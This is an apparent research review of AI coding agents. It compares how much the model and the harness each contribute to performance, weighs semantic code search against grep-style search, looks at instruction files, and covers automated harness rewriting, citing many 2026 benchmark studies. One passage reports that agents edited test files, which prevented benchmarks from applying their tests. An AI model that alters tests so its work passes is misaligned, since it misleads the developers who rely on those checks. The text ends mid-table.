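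Comparing more similar models lowers the model's share and raises the harness's share, even if the harnesses stay the same. Based on Bulut's Terminal-Bench figures, keeping only models whose variance was a tenth as large, 0.24 instead of 2.40, would lower the model's share from 88% to 43% and raise the harness's share from 8% to 39%.

*Agents' Last Exam* shows the same thing with real scores. The five best models in the fixed harness ranged from 14.1% to 21.1%, a spread of 7.0 points instead of 16.8. GPT-5.5's spread across five harnesses was 4.9 points, so the model still mattered more, but not by much. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, most of the difference attributed to the model comes from Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged within a point of each other, and the harnesses were about as close for those two models.

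Makers of coding tools usually choose among a few leading models. The model accounts for less of the difference between agents built on those models than between agents on a full leaderboard.

The tasks also affect how close models are. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in the same four harnesses on several benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the models' average scores ranged from 7% to 54%. On TUA-Bench, which tests general work in a terminal, they ranged only from 57% to 64%. The variance in the published scores divides as follows:

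| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |

The average scores of the four harnesses differed by about 6 or 7 points on both benchmarks. The harness accounted for a much larger share of the difference on TUA-Bench because the models' scores were much closer there. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, found a similar balance between model and harness. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and several models' scores differed by less than that.

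Even when the model accounts for 88% of the difference between agents, the harness can change which of two strong models scores higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in the OpenHands harness but lost to it by 30 points in PI. Much of the 88% comes from the gap between these two models and the weaker ones, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The answer can also depend on how a study summarizes its scores. A range depends only on the best and worst results, so a single harness can widen it considerably. *Doc2Harness* (2026) compares the 27.4-point range for harnesses in Claw-SWE-Bench with a 29.4-point range for models, which makes the two look equally important, but GenericAgent's low scores account for much of the harness range.

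Time limits also affect the split between model and harness. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Some of the variance attributed to the harness is therefore a difference in speed.

How much the harness appears to matter also depends on how attempts are counted. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and their makers' harnesses. When each model was scored on the best of its three attempts, the choice of harness changed its score by at most 0.035. The average over all three attempts depended more on the harness, especially for Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored 0.055 higher in its maker's harness than in Claude Code. The models ranked in the same order under both scoring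 methods.

*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is harder to reconcile with Bulut because it also uses Terminal-Bench 2.0. It concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. If Bulut's bell curves were exactly right, picking the best model would gain roughly three times as much as picking the best harness, because the model effects are about three times as spread out.

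One possible explanation is that when scores are lopsided, the spread between options can be a poor guide to the gain from picking the best one. Suppose five models score 10, 55, 60, 60 and 65 in an average harness, and five harnesses add −5, −5, 0, 0 and 10 points to any model's score. The variance between models is almost 14 times the variance between harnesses, mainly because of the one weak model. But switching from the middle model to the best one adds only 5 points, while switching from the middle harness to the best one adds 10.

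Picking a harness for one particular model can also capture a favorable pairing, which an average over all models would hide.

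## Does better code retrieval make a better tool?

Steve Yegge predicted in 2023 that code search would help decide which coding tools won. Today, most tools find code with semantic search, agentic search, or both.

### Two ways to find code

Semantic search finds code by meaning, using an index that the tool builds in advance. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, part of the code editor's documentation, describes the process:

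1. The tool splits the code into chunks, such as functions and classes.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool stores the vectors in a database.
3. Every five minutes, the tool looks for changed files and replaces only their vectors.
4. When the agent searches, the same embedding model turns the query into a vector, and the database returns the chunks with the closest vectors.

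A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector **q** and a chunk vector **c**, it is

similarity = (**q** · **c**) / (|**q**| |**c**|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the query "where do we check usernames?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a chunk of `validators.py` has (0.6, 0.8), and a chunk that sets the login page's colors has (0, 1). The chunks' similarities to the query are 0.96 and 0.6, so the search ranks the `validators.py` chunk first. The query and the code don't need to share any words. In Cursor's own example, a question about authentication leads to `session.ts`, which never contains the word "authentication".

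Agentic search needs no index. The model writes a text search, often with the command `grep`, reads the matches, and uses them to choose the next search or a file to open. In the Django example, the model searched for "UsernameValidator" and then opened `validators.py`. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which the main agent sends a second agent, called a subagent, to explore the code. The subagent has its own context window and returns only a summary, which keeps long lists of matches out of the main agent's window.

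An index is cheap to build. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues spent less than a dollar on embedding 15 projects. Building and running the software that keeps the index up to date costs more. Agentic search always reads the current code, but each new session may have to repeat the same exploration. *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026) gives an example in which text searches and file reads used 6,314 tokens to find out how one feature worked, while the chunks from an index came to 424. Rogut works for turbopuffer, a search database company whose customers include Cursor and Anthropic.

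The two designs also fail differently. Semantic search may return code that resembles the query but is irrelevant to the task. It is poor at finding every use of a function, because that requires matching an exact name. Splitting the code for indexing can separate a method from the class needed to understand it, and an outdated index can return code that has since changed. Agentic search misses code when the model doesn't search for the right words, and a common word can produce more matches than the model can use.

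### Tests on questions about code

Cursor reported in November 2025 that its agent answered questions about codebases 12.5% more accurately with both semantic and text search than with text search alone. The conference organizer AI Engineer (2026) notes that this is a relative gain on Cursor's internal benchmark. An agent that answered 60% of questions correctly would rise to 67.5%, not 72.5%.

Cursor also tested semantic search with real users, and the effects there were much smaller. According to ZenML's *enhancing ai coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025), users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had semantic search, and 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. When the agent lacked semantic search, users sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction.

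Rogut points out that these averages include many requests for which semantic search is of little use. If only one request in ten needed it, for example, an average gain of 0.3% could mean a gain of 3% on those requests. The online test therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit for some users, but it shows that a 12.5% gain in answering questions didn't lead to an equal gain in usable code.

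Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found a larger advantage for semantic search in August 2026. They tested two agent designs on 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects. One agent had semantic search, a file reader and a view of the folder structure, but no text search. The other planned the work and sent a subagent to explore with text searches and file reads. Four models answered every question in both designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

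Semantic search answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for deep agentic search. Each correct answer cost $0.32 with semantic search and $0.74 without it. The gap in accuracy varied greatly between models:

| Model | Semantic search | Deep agentic search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | 10.0 points |
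| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | 49.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | 10.6 points |

Without Gemini 3 Flash, the average gap is about 9 points instead of 19. Much of the remaining gap may come from using a subagent rather than from how it searched. In 41.8% of the deep agentic failures, the problem arose when the two agents handed work to each other, and in 91% of those cases the main agent still gave a confident answer. A single agent that ran its own text searches couldn't fail this way, but the study didn't include one.

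The test conditions also favored the index, since the code never changed. The advantage of semantic search tended to be smaller in larger projects, which conflicts with Cursor's result. It was still 13.7 points on the 100-point grading scale in the largest project, which had about 861,000 lines of Python.

### Tests on finished changes

Programmers usually want a working change, and the evidence that semantic search helps produce one is weaker. GitHub added semantic search to its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. It reports in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* that the agent finished tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality.

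*ContextBench* (2026) measures both the search and the result. Expert developers marked the code that an agent would need to see for each of 1,136 programming tasks. On a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 had these results in five harnesses:

| Harness | Main way of finding code | Needed files found | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Command line | 68.2% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Semantic search | 60.9% | 45.2% |
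| SWE-agent | Special file tools | 72.6% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file tools | 73.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of links between parts of the code | 71.7% | 51.2% |

The plain command line did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods, a result that *ContextBench* likens to the "bitter lesson". But the harnesses differ in more than search. Agentless, for example, follows a fixed series of stages instead of letting the model decide what to do next, so its low score is weak evidence against semantic search. Changing the model had a larger effect. In mini-SWE-agent, the pass rate ranged from 36.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

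*Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a code index by switching one on and off in the same harness, SuperCoder. The index combined semantic search, keyword search and a map of which functions call which. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python three times with each setup. The paper also tested OpenCode, which relies on text search.

| | SuperCoder, index on | SuperCoder, index off | OpenCode |
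|---|---|---|---|
| A needed file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Pass rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Average number of turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The index raised SuperCoder's pass rate by 8.5 points, and chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.003). This is the best evidence that an index can help a strong model fix more bugs. But SuperCoder with the index beat OpenCode by a smaller margin, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). Without the index, SuperCoder was also much slower than OpenCode to reach the right file, even though both had text search. Some of the 8.5 points may therefore come from a harness that worked poorly without its index. Bhola and colleagues work for SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder.

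In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they changed only an agent's search tool. On 96 tasks, they measured how often the agent edited exactly the right set of files. That share varied by only about 4 percentage points across an ordinary command line, a keyword index, a semantic index and a system that chose between methods. On 30 of the tasks, it ranged from 3% to 30% across models. The researchers didn't run tests on the edited code, so the results don't show whether the agents fixed the bugs.

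### Why do the gains shrink?

To solve a task, an agent usually has to find the relevant code and then make the right change. Roughly,

chance of solving = chance of finding × chance of fixing once found

Suppose an index raises from 40% to 80% the share of tasks in which an agent's first search finds the right file. If the agent finds the file at some point in the run in 90% of tasks without the index and 95% with it, the index mainly saves time. If the agent then fixes the bug in 55% of the tasks where it finds the file, its pass rate rises only from 49.5% to about 52%.

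Something similar probably happened in SuperCoder. Without the index, a needed file was among the first five in 44.3% of runs, but the agent solved 41.9% of the tasks. If it had solved only tasks in which it found a file that early, its success rate on them would have been nearly 95%, compared with 60% by the same calculation with the index on. The agent without an index almost certainly found many of the files later and still fixed the bugs.

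The way Bhola and colleagues counted files may also exaggerate the difference. They counted every file a text search returned toward the first five, but counted files from the index's results only if the agent went on to use them. A text search with many irrelevant matches could therefore push the right file out of the first five, even if the model opened that file next.

Models can also make up for some weaknesses of text search by guessing which words the code contains. Xue and colleagues tested this with BM25, a formula that ranks files by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right files were nearer the top.

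On bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, semantic search led BM25 by 0.121 when both methods searched short chunks. Letting BM25 search whole files reduced the lead to 0.034. When a language model added likely function names, file names and error terms to the query, BM25 scored 0.613, ahead of semantic search at 0.532. The same extra words improved semantic search much less. A coding agent does much the same as that language model when it picks its own search terms, which helps explain why agents work well without an index.

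An agent may not use the code it finds. *ContextBench* calls this a "usage drop", and a higher score means more unused code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored below 0.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 scored about 0.43 and also solved fewer tasks. A better index could not have prevented the mistake in the Django example, because the agent opened the right file and saw both validators but corrected only one.

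Agents still fail to find code. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) recorded agents looking for related tests, files relevant to a review comment, and the source of an error. On 27% to 35% of 287 such problems, the agents never touched any file they needed. Qin and Xie didn't test any code changes, so they don't claim that these failures are the main reason agents produce bad ones.

### Does Cursor's agent still use its index?

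According to Cursor's documentation, its agent chooses text search for specific names, and semantic search followed by text search for questions about behavior. For broad exploration, it can send a subagent with a faster model. The website Tech Dev Notes (2026) described the two kinds of search similarly on June 26.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, however, a user with a fully indexed project of 250 files saw only text searches and file reads in the agent's logs, with both Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Someone who was apparently on Cursor's staff replied that this was normal, and that the agent currently relied mainly on text search and file reading, especially with newer models like Composer 2.5 that Cursor had tuned for that kind of search. They added that the index "still helps with retrieval", and that text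 search was often faster and more accurate in a project of that size.

Semantic search therefore no longer seems to be the agent's main method by default, at least in small projects. The thread has no date, but Opus 4.8 came out well after Cursor's 2025 tests, so the gains in those tests may not apply to the current agent. Claude Code moved away from semantic search earlier. Rogut cites Boris Cherny as saying that early versions had a local vector database, and that agentic search was simpler and worked better.

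A model trained to use text search may also make poor use of an index. Rogut suggests this is one reason adding semantic search to Claude Code might help less than it does in a tool designed around semantic search. If so, the value of an index depends partly on the model using it, and a tool maker may not get Cursor's gains by adding the same kind of search to a different model.

### Do instruction files help?

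Developers can also supply context by writing it down. Many projects have a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that describes how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions agents should follow. In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found one or both files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They ran four combinations of model and harness on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, with no file, the developers' file, or a model-written one. On average, the developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by 2, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds of file increased the average cost of a run, by up to about a fifth.

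Many of the files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the right code in fewer steps. The agents did follow instructions. For instance, they used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also searched more and ran more tests, which explains much of the extra cost.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear benefit with newer models either. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri tested Claude Code on only 15 tasks and Codex on 17, so the results rule out only effects larger than about 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

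Khatri also looked at runs that had failed by only a few tests. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and no fact from the instruction file would have corrected it.

One file did seem to save time. It included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. Its working time fell by about a quarter, although this comes from only five tasks.

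These results don't contradict Lopopolo's account of the benefits of writing down design decisions that had existed only in chat messages. An agent can often find the test command or the folder structure on its own, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that the project doesn't already contain. Their tests also can't measure whether an agent followed a team's naming rules or preferred design, which is often why developers write these files.

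A longer instruction file is not necessarily better. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), a study of five Python libraries, found that covering more kinds of instruction didn't guarantee better code. An outdated file can do harm, because agents may follow it even when the existing code contradicts it, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), which tested Claude Code and Codex in 320 runs. An instruction file needs upkeep, as a search index does, but a person usually has to do it.

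### Where retrieval still matters

Semantic search is most useful when the person asking doesn't know what something is named in the code. Rogut added it to Claude Code and ran 50 tasks based on *ContextBench*. It helped when several files did similar things under different names, such as handling the same operation for several databases. Text search did better once the agent had found a useful name and could follow it from file to file.

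In the same test, the share of opened files that the task required rose from 65% to 87%. Part of this gain came from a rule that limited each read to 50 lines. Unmodified Claude Code opened more irrelevant files but also found more of the necessary ones. For a change that affects many files, missing one of them may be worse than reading a few irrelevant ones.

Smaller models seem to benefit more from better retrieval. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to find the right files in about two semantic searches, and it chose files more accurately than it did with text search at every stage of training. With text search, a model has to guess the project's vocabulary and refine its queries, which is harder for a weak model. Training can also improve agentic search. In *CodeGrep* (2026), a model trained to search for code produced highly accurate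 results on 43.0% of tasks, compared with 7.0% each for keyword and semantic search.

Indexing plausibly helps in large codebases, but the evidence is mixed. Cursor's online test supports it, as does *InfCode-C++* (2025), which reports that removing semantic search from an agent for large C++ projects cut its pass rate from 25.6% to 19.4%. However, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in larger Python projects. The number of files may matter less than how easily a model can predict the names in them.

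A tool can combine retrieval methods. Xue and colleagues combined the rankings from semantic search and BM25, and the result beat either one alone, including on 539 queries they had set aside for a final test. They couldn't find a reliable way to predict which method would work better for a particular query, so using both was safer than choosing one.

Almost all of the controlled tests used public code, which the models may have seen in training. Familiarity with the code makes function names easier to guess, so text search may do better in these tests than it would on a company's private code. Yegge's original argument was about private code, and the closest test of it is probably Cursor's online experiment, in which people worked on their own projects.

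## Have tools improved through new models or new harnesses?

Coding tools have changed their models, prompts and search methods many times since 2023, often all at once. Researchers can separate the effects of these changes by freezing either the model or the harness and updating the other.

Suppose an old tool solves 40% of a set of tasks. A new model in the old harness solves 65%, the old model in a new harness solves 42%, and the new model and harness together solve 72%. The new model alone adds 25 points and the new harness alone adds 2. The other 5 points of the 32-point improvement appear only when the two are combined.

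### Thirty-five releases of one harness

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source terminal agent, with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The sample matched the benchmark's mix of difficulty, with 20 tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, 25 that would take up to an hour, and five that would take longer.

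The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, and their scores did not clearly rise over time. The rank correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.21 (p = 0.23), where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before it. One of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39.0%. Token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as "nearly double".

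Newer releases took 18% more turns and started with an 8% longer prompt, which the harness resends every turn. One update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Token use rose 52% from one release to the next, while the pass rate stayed at 26.0%. The update passed all the project's automated checks because none measured how well the agent worked or how many tokens it used.

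The two runs of a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. Among 35 equally good releases, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but newer releases were not reliably better than older ones.

The study could have missed a modest improvement. With only 35 releases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also stopped each run after ten minutes, which may have hurt the later releases because they took more turns. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so even the first release tested had a working set of tools. The results therefore show what a few months of updates added to a working harness, not how much the harness itself contributed.

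Testing with a frozen model could also understate the gains from later releases if those releases work better with newer models. Liu and Han's small test of Claude Code showed little sign of this, since Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in a year-old release as in the current one.

### New models in plain harnesses

Tools improve much more when the harness stays simple and the model improves. With only a command line, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of its SWE-bench tasks in 2024. In Liu and Han's 2026 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 92% of 436 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which is also a simple harness. The two sets of tasks differ, and some fixes have leaked into training data, so the true improvement is smaller than 81 points. Even so, the harness probably doesn't account for most of it.

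Not every new model helps. In the same harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did no better on the hard tasks than its predecessor, V4-Flash.

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, cover more models and longer tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the calculation. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

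*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>]

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *b* = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR (2026) points out that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for four hours, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

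The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours by November 2026 for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The paper estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

METR normally tests models in its own harnesses, where they did about as well as in Claude Code and Codex, so the engineering in those products can't explain the trend. But part of the growth could come from improvements to METR's harnesses, or from newer models suiting them better, because METR doesn't run every model in one unchanging harness.

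A harness change would have to double the time horizon to match 3.6 months of progress at this rate. Boris Cherny estimates that engineering around the model adds a gain of 10–20%. If that meant a 10–20% longer time horizon, it would equal two to four weeks of progress.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

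Progress on real work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. These figures weaken the case that models are improving real work as fast as benchmark results suggest, but they don't show that harnesses are improving it faster.

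Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. The timing suggests that a change in the models caused the acceleration, although the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

### Can deliberate work improve a harness faster?

Qwen Code's developers were adding features, fixing bugs and supporting more languages, and none of the project's checks measured pass rates. A team trying to raise them might do better. Zhang and colleagues, whose own experiment found that harnesses mattered more than models, cite an automated system that raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model.

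The figure comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They started with a bare harness that gave GPT-5.4 a command line and little else, then repeated these steps:

1. GPT-5.4 attempts all 89 tasks in the current harness, more than once each.
2. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why runs failed or succeeded.
3. A third agent edits the harness and records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break.
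4. After the next round of attempts, the system compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that did not work.

All three agents ran on GPT-5.4. Ten rounds took about 32 hours, and the best harness they produced scored 5.1 points higher than Codex. Most of the useful changes were in code and stored lessons. When each was added alone to the original harness, the new memory file raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools raised it by 3.3, and the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3.

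The harness probably improved by less than the measured 7.3 points. Lin and colleagues scored the harness on the same 89 tasks that the system had used to write it, and picked the best of ten rounds. If chance typically moved each round's score by 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses would score about 3 points above their average.

Zhang and colleagues also write that this system produces "double-digit pass-rate gains" on leading models. But the only double-digit gain that Lin and colleagues report is 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model that started at 51.7%. With the original harness, a bare command line, GPT-5.4 was already within 2.2 points of Codex, which also weakens the case for elaborate harnesses.

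### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

On SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues' finished harness solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, only two more than the bare harness (75.2%), but it used 12% fewer tokens. The finished harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same Terminal-Bench tasks as before. The changes were therefore not specific to GPT-5.4, but they could still be specific to those tasks.

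In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite a bare harness using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best version using ten others, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

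With only 34 test tasks and two runs of each, the study can't rule out a gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also gave the system less to work with by turning off a component that borrowed ideas from public coding agents and using only one attempt per task in each round. Even so, if the harness itself had improved by 7 points, at least some of that gain should have appeared in the results.

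They also compared rewriting the harness with trying each task again. When a model made five attempts at each task and chose the one it judged best, without seeing the tests, the average rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Rewriting the harness without seeing the tests gave 67.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to rewriting, because a tool maker pays for a better harness once but for extra attempts on every task, though the harness is only worth paying for if it also works on new tasks.

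Letting the agent rewrite its harness helped much more on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover each game's rules by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 with a well-designed fixed harness and 77.5 when it could add its own notes, tools and instructions during play. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less room for such gains because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. However, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that one improved harness would work across many games, let alone many programming projects.

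*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a rewritten harness can help with new programming tasks. The researchers used the same automated method for all 24 combinations of eight programming languages and three models. For each combination, the method rewrote a minimal harness using 20 bug fixes, and the researchers tested the result on 50 others.

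Most of the new harnesses beat the minimal one, and 14 of the 24 matched or beat mini-SWE-agent, a general harness designed by a person. No model gained from them in Python, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

The improvements came largely from preventing mistakes. Agents submitted code that did not compile, finished without running the relevant test, or edited test files, and those edits prevented the benchmark from applying its own tests. The problem with edited tests is partly an artifact of the benchmark, since programmers often want an agent to update tests. In Python, the models rarely made the mistakes the researchers could detect. GPT-5-mini rarely made them in any language, but it failed because it couldn't locate the faulty code or write a correct fix, and no added rule solved that.

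Some of these lessons work in other programming languages. Yang and colleagues moved harnesses unchanged between five languages, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 18 of 20 cases the borrowed harness did better than the minimal one. On average, a borrowed harness gave 63% of the gain from one written for that language. The worst result came from moving a JavaScript harness to TypeScript. Its instructions included running the tests but not checking the types, and TypeScript code can pass its tests while failing the type check.

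### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Among the mistakes they could detect, Yang and colleagues found none that the model could repair only with the new harness. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether harnesses extend what models can do, though not on programming benchmarks. They measured pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. A harness that raises pass@1 but not pass@64 helps the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, but adds few new ones.

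That is roughly what happened on LawBench, where a model predicts the criminal charges in a legal case. On a single attempt, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimized harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic harness by 16 points. With 64 attempts, the larger model led by 4 points. Another test requires searching for facts. On its hardest questions, none of the 40 harnesses from one optimization run raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score above that of a 32-billion-parameter model.

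A harness can enable a model to do new tasks by giving it missing information. For a question about a film's producer, the basic harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the necessary page in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the producer by name, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Gaining access to an error log or a design document might help a coding agent in the same way.

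More frequent successes still help users, since most people want a tool to work the first time. But the LawBench result suggests that a smaller model in a better harness may not be equivalent to a larger model, even when their single-attempt scores match.

### Do better models write better harnesses?

If models write the harnesses, a new model can improve a tool both by running in its harness and by rewriting that harness. The same model did both jobs in the experiments by Lin, Wang and Yang, so the two effects are hard to separate.

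*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of models and harnesses by asking five models to improve harnesses for other models, which were kept fixed. The tasks were document research, web-style research, general assistant questions and Terminal-Bench. Each model could edit the harness and test it within a limit, and the researchers scored the final harness on tasks the model had not seen.

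Claude Opus 5 wrote the best harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the worst. The starting harness scored 24.1% on Terminal-Bench. Working in OpenCode, Opus 5 raised that score by about 21 points and GPT-5.6 Terra raised it by about 5. The harness a model worked in while writing had a less consistent effect. Models did better in their makers' own harnesses than in OpenCode in ten of 20 comparisons and worse in the other ten.

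Newer models also wrote better harnesses. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, covering November 2025 to July 2026, and kept the harness the models worked in fixed. The last release beat the first in all six comparisons. This is also direct evidence that models improved at a long programming task with no change in their tools.

The gains shrank quickly when the starting harness was already good. These are the average improvements across all five models, converted to percentage points:

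| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant questions | Nonworking stub | 0% | 31 points |
| General assistant questions | OpenCode | 47.5% | 9 points |
| General assistant questions | Research agent with tools | 59.6% | 1 point |
| Terminal-Bench | Nonworking stub | 0% | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 10 points |
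| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1 point |

A model that can turn a simple loop into a much better harness may therefore add little to a mature product. The study doesn't show what the same models could do with more time or with experienced engineers directing them.

On three of the four benchmarks, every final harness also kept only part of its gain when used with two models it had not been written for. The exception was the general assistant questions, where the stub had failed with every model, so any working harness was an improvement. A tool maker that optimizes its harness for one model may therefore have to repeat some of that work for the next, although the next model may be better at doing the work.

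## What still limits coding tools in real work?

The best coding agents now solve almost every task on a benchmark designed to be difficult. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%) in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The lowest of eleven scores was 87.2%, from the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent.

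Scores spread much further on a hard split of 51 tasks, from 52.9% for Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5. The split contains tasks that at least two of five model families failed, so it mainly shows how far the weaker systems lag. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were level on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30. Opus 5 failed only one, so the split can measure almost nothing about what the strongest systems still can't do.

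These scores suggest that a strong model in an ordinary harness can make most changes of this size once someone has fully specified them. They don't mean that agents can do 99% of a programmer's work, because every task comes with detailed requirements, and the public fixes predate the models and may be in their training data.

### How many earlier failures came from faulty tasks?

To produce the new version, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89. They count each of these 480 tasks once, under its main defect:

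| Defect | Tasks | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading or environment | 247 | A correct solution fails |
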